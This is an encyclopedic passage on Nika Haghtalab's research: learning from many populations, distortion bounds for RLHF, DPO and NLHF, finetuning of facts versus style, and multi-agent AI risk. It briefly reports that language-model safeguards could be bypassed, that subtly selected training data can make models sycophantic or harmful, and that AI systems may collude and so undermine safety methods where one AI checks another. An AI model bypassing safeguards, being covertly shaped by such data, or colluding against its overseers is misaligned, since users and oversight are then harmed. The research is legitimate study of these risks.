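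The proof that fewer rounds require more data uses hospitals of unequal difficulty. Suppose there are 100 hospitals. One needs 1,000 records, ten need 100 each and the other 89 need 10 each, but the learner doesn't know which is which, and records from one hospital reveal nothing about another. With three rounds, the learner can take 10 records from every hospital, then 100 from each of the 11 it hasn't yet learned, and finally 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 3,100. With two rounds, it has to skip a stage, for example by taking 100 from every hospital and then 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 11,000. For r rounds, a similar construction shows that an overhead of roughly k^(1/r) is unavoidable.

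When no rule is perfect, Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm uses on the order of (d + k)/ε² records in about √k rounds. For 50 hospitals this is about 7 rounds, again apart from constants and logarithms. The solution that reuses records takes on the order of ln k/ε² rounds, or about 1,600 at ε = 0.05. It isn't known whether ln k rounds are also enough in this case. They studied an abstract version of the problem in which an algorithm looks for the best weights on k populations and, in each round, can explore only slightly beyond the weights it has already tried. Most existing methods fit this description, and the number of rounds they need in the abstract problem grows as a power of k, so a much faster algorithm would have to work differently.

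### Doctoral students

Abhishek Shetty, who worked with Haghtalab on smoothed analysis, went on to a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT. One of the hosts there was Alexander Rakhlin, who in 2011 had posed the question about smoothed adversaries that the coupling argument later resolved. Shetty then accepted an assistant professorship at Georgia Tech starting in fall 2026.

Eric Zhao was a doctoral student from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhao's CV, and held a Google PhD Fellowship in the last year. Zhao joined OpenAI in July 2025 to work on language models and reasoning. The dblp bibliography *Eric Zhao 0003* lists several other papers with Haghtalab. One from 2023, also with Jordan, applies the same kind of game to multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to be accurate within many overlapping groups as well as overall.

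Kunhe Yang graduated in 2026 and moved to a postdoctoral position at Stanford. She works on the design and evaluation of algorithms when people or other AI systems act strategically. In 2025 she took part in Rising Stars, a programme for early-career researchers in electrical engineering and computer science. Her Rising Stars profile features her work on distortion in language model training.

Haghtalab co-supervised Alexander Wei with Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt, another Berkeley machine learning researcher, according to *Alexander Wei*, a Facebook Research profile from his 2022 fellowship with the company. Wei's 2023 thesis was titled "Learning and Decision-Making in Complex Environments", according to the CSAuthors bibliography *Alexander Wei*.

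### Awards and funding

"On-Demand Sampling" was one of 13 outstanding papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2022. The organisers praised its use of techniques from zero-sum games and its near-optimal results (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*). The National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute helped fund the work.

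In 2023 Haghtalab became an AI2050 Early Career Fellow of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. In her fellowship project, she seeks a common theory of the social and strategic problems that arise in machine learning, including robustness and fairness. Her fellowship profile also lists an exemplary-paper award in the artificial intelligence track of EC, the main conference on economics and computation.

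She won a Sloan Research Fellowship in computer science in 2024. These fellowships support early-career researchers, and hers was worth $75,000, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowship for Nika Haghtalab in Computer Science* (2024).

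## Language models, human preferences and interacting AI systems, 2023–2026

Developers train a large language model on a huge body of text and then shape its behaviour through further training, called post-training. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Haghtalab said that these methods make models more usable but "don't come with mathematical guarantees". She compared AI development to construction, where the depth of the foundations depends on the ground and the type of building. Similarly, she wants developers to plan for the setting in which people will use a model, including whether anyone will try to manipulate it.

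In papers from 2023 and 2024, she, Jacob Steinhardt and students including Alexander Wei found that people could bypass the safeguards then used in language models. Since then she has studied what a model learns when its training data come from many people who want different things, a question closer to her earlier theoretical work.

### Preference optimization

Preference optimization is a common form of post-training. People choose between two answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer people choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model, whose scores for answers match people's choices as closely as possible, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

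Both methods treat the choices as if one person had made them all. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang asked whether the resulting model satisfies real users even on average. Paul Gölz is at Cornell, and Kunhe Yang was then Haghtalab's doctoral student.

They assumed that each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If a user values one answer at u and another at v, the probability of choosing the first is 1/(1 + e^(−β(u − v))). The parameter β describes how decisive users are: they choose almost at random when β is close to 0, and nearly always choose the answer they value more when β is very large, even if the difference in value is small.

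Suppose 80% of users value answer A at 0.1 and answer B at 0, while the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 10, users in the majority choose A about 73% of the time, and users in the minority almost never do, so A wins about 58% of all comparisons. But the average benefit to users is 0.08 for A and 0.20 for B, so a method that picks the winner provides only 40% of the benefit it could.

Distortion is the largest such ratio that a method can produce across all possible populations of users. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Ariel Procaccia, Haghtalab's doctoral adviser, introduced the concept in voting theory in 2006. Voting theorists usually assume that people always vote for the option they prefer, so a ballot doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. In the Bradley–Terry model, people choose less consistently when their preferences are weaker, so their choices provide some of that information.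 At β = 4.6, for example, the majority's slight preference for A makes its choices inconsistent enough that A wins only 49% of comparisons, and the method would correctly pick B.

### How much benefit each method can lose

Some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Suppose β is 10 again, but the minority grows to 31.6% of users. A and B now each win half of their comparisons, although B's average benefit is 0.316 and A's is 0.068. Now add many more answers that users value exactly as they value A. Every comparison between two answers is an even bet, so if each user makes only one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes B from the others. Any method can only guess, and it will lose a factor of about 4.6. Gölz and colleagues used populations of this kind to show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

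(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5 at β = 10 and close to β/2 whenever β is large.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this limit. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a mix of answers and try to win as many comparisons as possible. In equilibrium, a player's mix wins at least half the time on average against any other permitted mix. This includes the mix that would benefit users most, even though the developer doesn't know which mix that is.

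Gölz and colleagues turned this into a guarantee about benefit by bounding the Bradley–Terry curve with straight lines. At β = 10, the probability that a user chooses an answer worth u over one worth v is at most about 1/2 + 2.5u − 0.5v. Averaging over users gives the same inequality for the average benefits of the NLHF mix and the best mix. Since the NLHF mix wins at least half the time, 2.5 times its average benefit must be at least 0.5 times that of the best mix. The best mix's average benefit is therefore at most five times that of the NLHF mix.

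RLHF has a weaker guarantee because its scores rank answers by their overall share of wins, which depends on the answers they were compared with. The difference is much larger when developers limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, as they usually do.

Suppose β is 10 and almost everyone values answer X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while three users in 10,000 value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Z appears in the comparisons about 22,000 times as often as X or Y. X wins about 27 in 100,000 comparisons against Z, and Y wins about 35 because a few users strongly prefer it, so RLHF gives Y a higher score than X. If the starting model almost never produces Z, the limit on drift from that model can prevent it from learning to produce Z. RLHF then moves nearly all of the model's answers to Y, although X would give users more than 300 times the average benefit.

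This loss can grow exponentially with β. It has no upper limit if the developer can choose which answers to pair instead of drawing the two independently. The table gives the bounds for large β and unlimited data.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and β²/4 | At least exponential in β, and unbounded for some ways of pairing answers |
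| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

To judge what these bounds mean in practice, Gölz and colleagues considered users who choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time. For these users, β = 4.6 and NLHF has a distortion of 2.34, so they receive at least 43% of the best achievable average benefit. Gölz and colleagues did not determine how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. The example with X, Y and Z depends on a severe mismatch between the compared answers and the starting model's answers.

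The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous language models. Its ranking comes from a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's choices, so the top model could be about β times less useful on average than another model. The leaderboard also tests new and highly ranked models more often, and with some uneven ways of pairing models, this gap has no limit.

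### Objections and later results

The 2.5-fold loss in the first example requires one user's 0.1 and another's 1 to be on the same scale. *Distortion of AI Alignment* ties this scale to how consistently users choose. It assumes the same β for everyone, so a user who values two answers almost equally will often switch between them. But people can also be inconsistent because they are in a hurry, so a user who cares a great deal but clicks carelessly looks the same in the data as one who hardly cares.

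*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies two broader assumptions in such work, that a utility function can represent what people want and that aligning AI with many people means combining their preferences. The distortion framework relies on both. Haghtalab said in her interview with Schmidt Sciences that people struggle to rank what they want from a system, "let alone assign values". Her framework assumes that such values exist, though it doesn't ask users to state them.

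A high average can also be unfair. In the first example, B is the better answer on average, but it gives 80% of users nothing. Gölz and colleagues consider high average benefit necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population, and they leave fairness as an open question.

Haghtalab later revisited the verdict on RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, written with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. The paper analyses a version of RLHF that clips rewards to keep them from becoming too extreme. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", but this concerns the clipped version and doesn't remove the earlier worst cases for RLHF without clipping. The abstract for her keynote on distortion, in the programme for TTIC's workshop *Learning in an Agentic World* at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, still describes RLHF's loss as potentially unbounded.

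Other researchers have looked for ways around the lower bound. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany, Procaccia and colleagues found that even minimal information about the people making the comparisons can improve the result. With full feedback from every type of user, a method can learn the best single policy.

A developer who knows something about users can also give them different answers. In the first example, giving A to the majority and B to the minority yields an average benefit of 0.28, more than any single answer. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method that extends the NLHF guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. Handling each combination of ten overlapping groups separately could require 1,024 learning problems. Their method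 learns one policy from one comparison per user. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups still require more data.

Brodkey and colleagues tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF, where 1 means that a group does as well as it would with its own best fixed mix. Losses on real preferences can evidently be small. But the researchers simulated the comparisons from the ratings, so the test doesn't show whether people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

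### Teaching models style and facts

Like preference optimization, finetuning is a way to change a finished model. A company trains the model further on a small dataset of its own. Developers commonly advise using finetuning to teach a style and other methods to supply new facts. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) tested this advice on Google's Gemini 1.5 models in *From Style to Facts*.

They began with one experiment on style and one on facts. For style, they rewrote 1,500 chatbot exchanges in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic and sycophantic, and finetuned a separate model on each tone. Another language model then tried to match ten answers to the ten tones, and got 96.3% of the matches right. For facts, they finetuned models on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after Gemini's original training data ended. The models correctly answered only 11% of questions about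 the articles.

Style versus facts was not the only difference between these experiments. Each tone model had to learn one trait from conversations like those in the test, while the Wikipedia models had to learn hundreds of facts, many of them numerical, from long articles and then answer exam questions. To separate these differences, Zhao and colleagues finetuned nearly 700 models on 20, 200 or 4,000 facts each. They varied the format of the training text and the kind of fact, and used real subjects, invented ones and personas for the model to adopt. They gave each model six tests, including direct questions, gaps to fill in an article and reasoning problems. They kept only questions that a model could answer five times out of five when the relevant information was in its prompt.

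Question-and-answer pairs were generally the best training format, and articles were among the worst. Models trained on questions and answers even did better at filling gaps in articles than models trained on articles. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. The models usually gave a figure of the right size but not the correct one, as when one reported 912 donors to a campaign instead of 578. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts increased, even though the training data grew in proportion.

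Models that could state a fact when asked directly still often failed to use it as a step in a longer argument, even after training on similar arguments. Facts about a persona were not much easier to learn than facts about the outside world. Zhao and colleagues concluded that there is no fundamental divide between style and knowledge, and that the gap usually seen between them comes from differences in the amount and type of information, the training format and the test.

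Results were worse in an earlier study, *FineTuneBench* (2024), where Gemini models recalled at most 5% of new facts after finetuning, even from question-and-answer pairs, and often answered that an invented person didn't exist. *FineTuneBench* attributes this to Google's finetuning service being too weak to override the models' earlier training. Zhao and colleagues used about 10,000 characters of training text per fact, so their success with question-and-answer pairs may not carry over to a company that writes one question for each fact.

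### Hidden effects of training data

Finetuning can also teach a model something its developer didn't intend. In lecture slides published by MIT (2026), Abhishek Shetty described "subliminal effects", in which data that appear to concern one thing change a model's behaviour in another area. Haghtalab, Shetty and four other researchers studied these effects in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich et al., 2026). They proposed a general explanation based on a roughly linear structure in the logarithms of the probabilities that language models assign to text. If this explanation is right, a developer can't rule out unwanted effects by reading the examples one at a time, because the signal lies in the dataset as a whole.

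*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) provides further evidence from preference data, showing that selected parts of an existing dataset made several models more sycophantic or more likely to give harmful answers. It also offers a way to detect such effects by searching for a written instruction that would explain the choices in the data. On randomly selected data, the search almost always produced only generic instructions.

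### Risks from interacting AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, examines what can go wrong when AI systems act for different people and respond to one another. Haghtalab is one of its 44 authors. She is listed among the advisers, the last of five groups ordered by approximate size of contribution. According to a note in the report, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim, so the report's conclusions can't be taken as her views.

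Hammond and colleagues described three types of failure. The first is miscoordination, in which systems share a goal but choose incompatible ways to pursue it. In one experiment, they trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. The two sets of rules require drivers to move to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows how two systems that each follow sensible rules can fail together, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen on real roads, because the researchers chose rules that clash.

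Conflict arises when systems have different goals and miss an outcome that would be better for all of them. Hammond and colleagues cited tests in which language models shared a resource, such as fish in a lake. Even the best models kept it from running out in only 54% of runs. Making each system faithful to its user wouldn't solve this problem, because the users may have competing interests.

The third type, collusion, is cooperation where people want competition. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors. Pricing algorithms can learn that avoiding competition is profitable even if no one instructs them to collude. Similar cooperation could undermine safety methods that rely on one AI system to check another.

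Hammond and colleagues also listed seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

- private information;
- networks that spread errors;
- competitive pressures that favour harmful behaviour;
- feedback between systems that adapt to one another;
- difficulty in making credible promises;
- abilities or goals that emerge only in a group;
- new security weaknesses.

They expected miscoordination to decline as AI systems become better at communicating, but warned that greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse. Their recommendations included testing systems together before release and developing secure ways for them to interact.

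### Public statements on AI safety

In her interview with Schmidt Sciences, Haghtalab said that "we haven't lost control of how AI systems are being developed" and that developers can still make decisions that lead to better systems. She also called for more public discussion of where training data come from and how much control people have over their own data. The interview is undated but mentions her 2024 Sloan Fellowship, so her remark about control may predate the AI systems of 2026.
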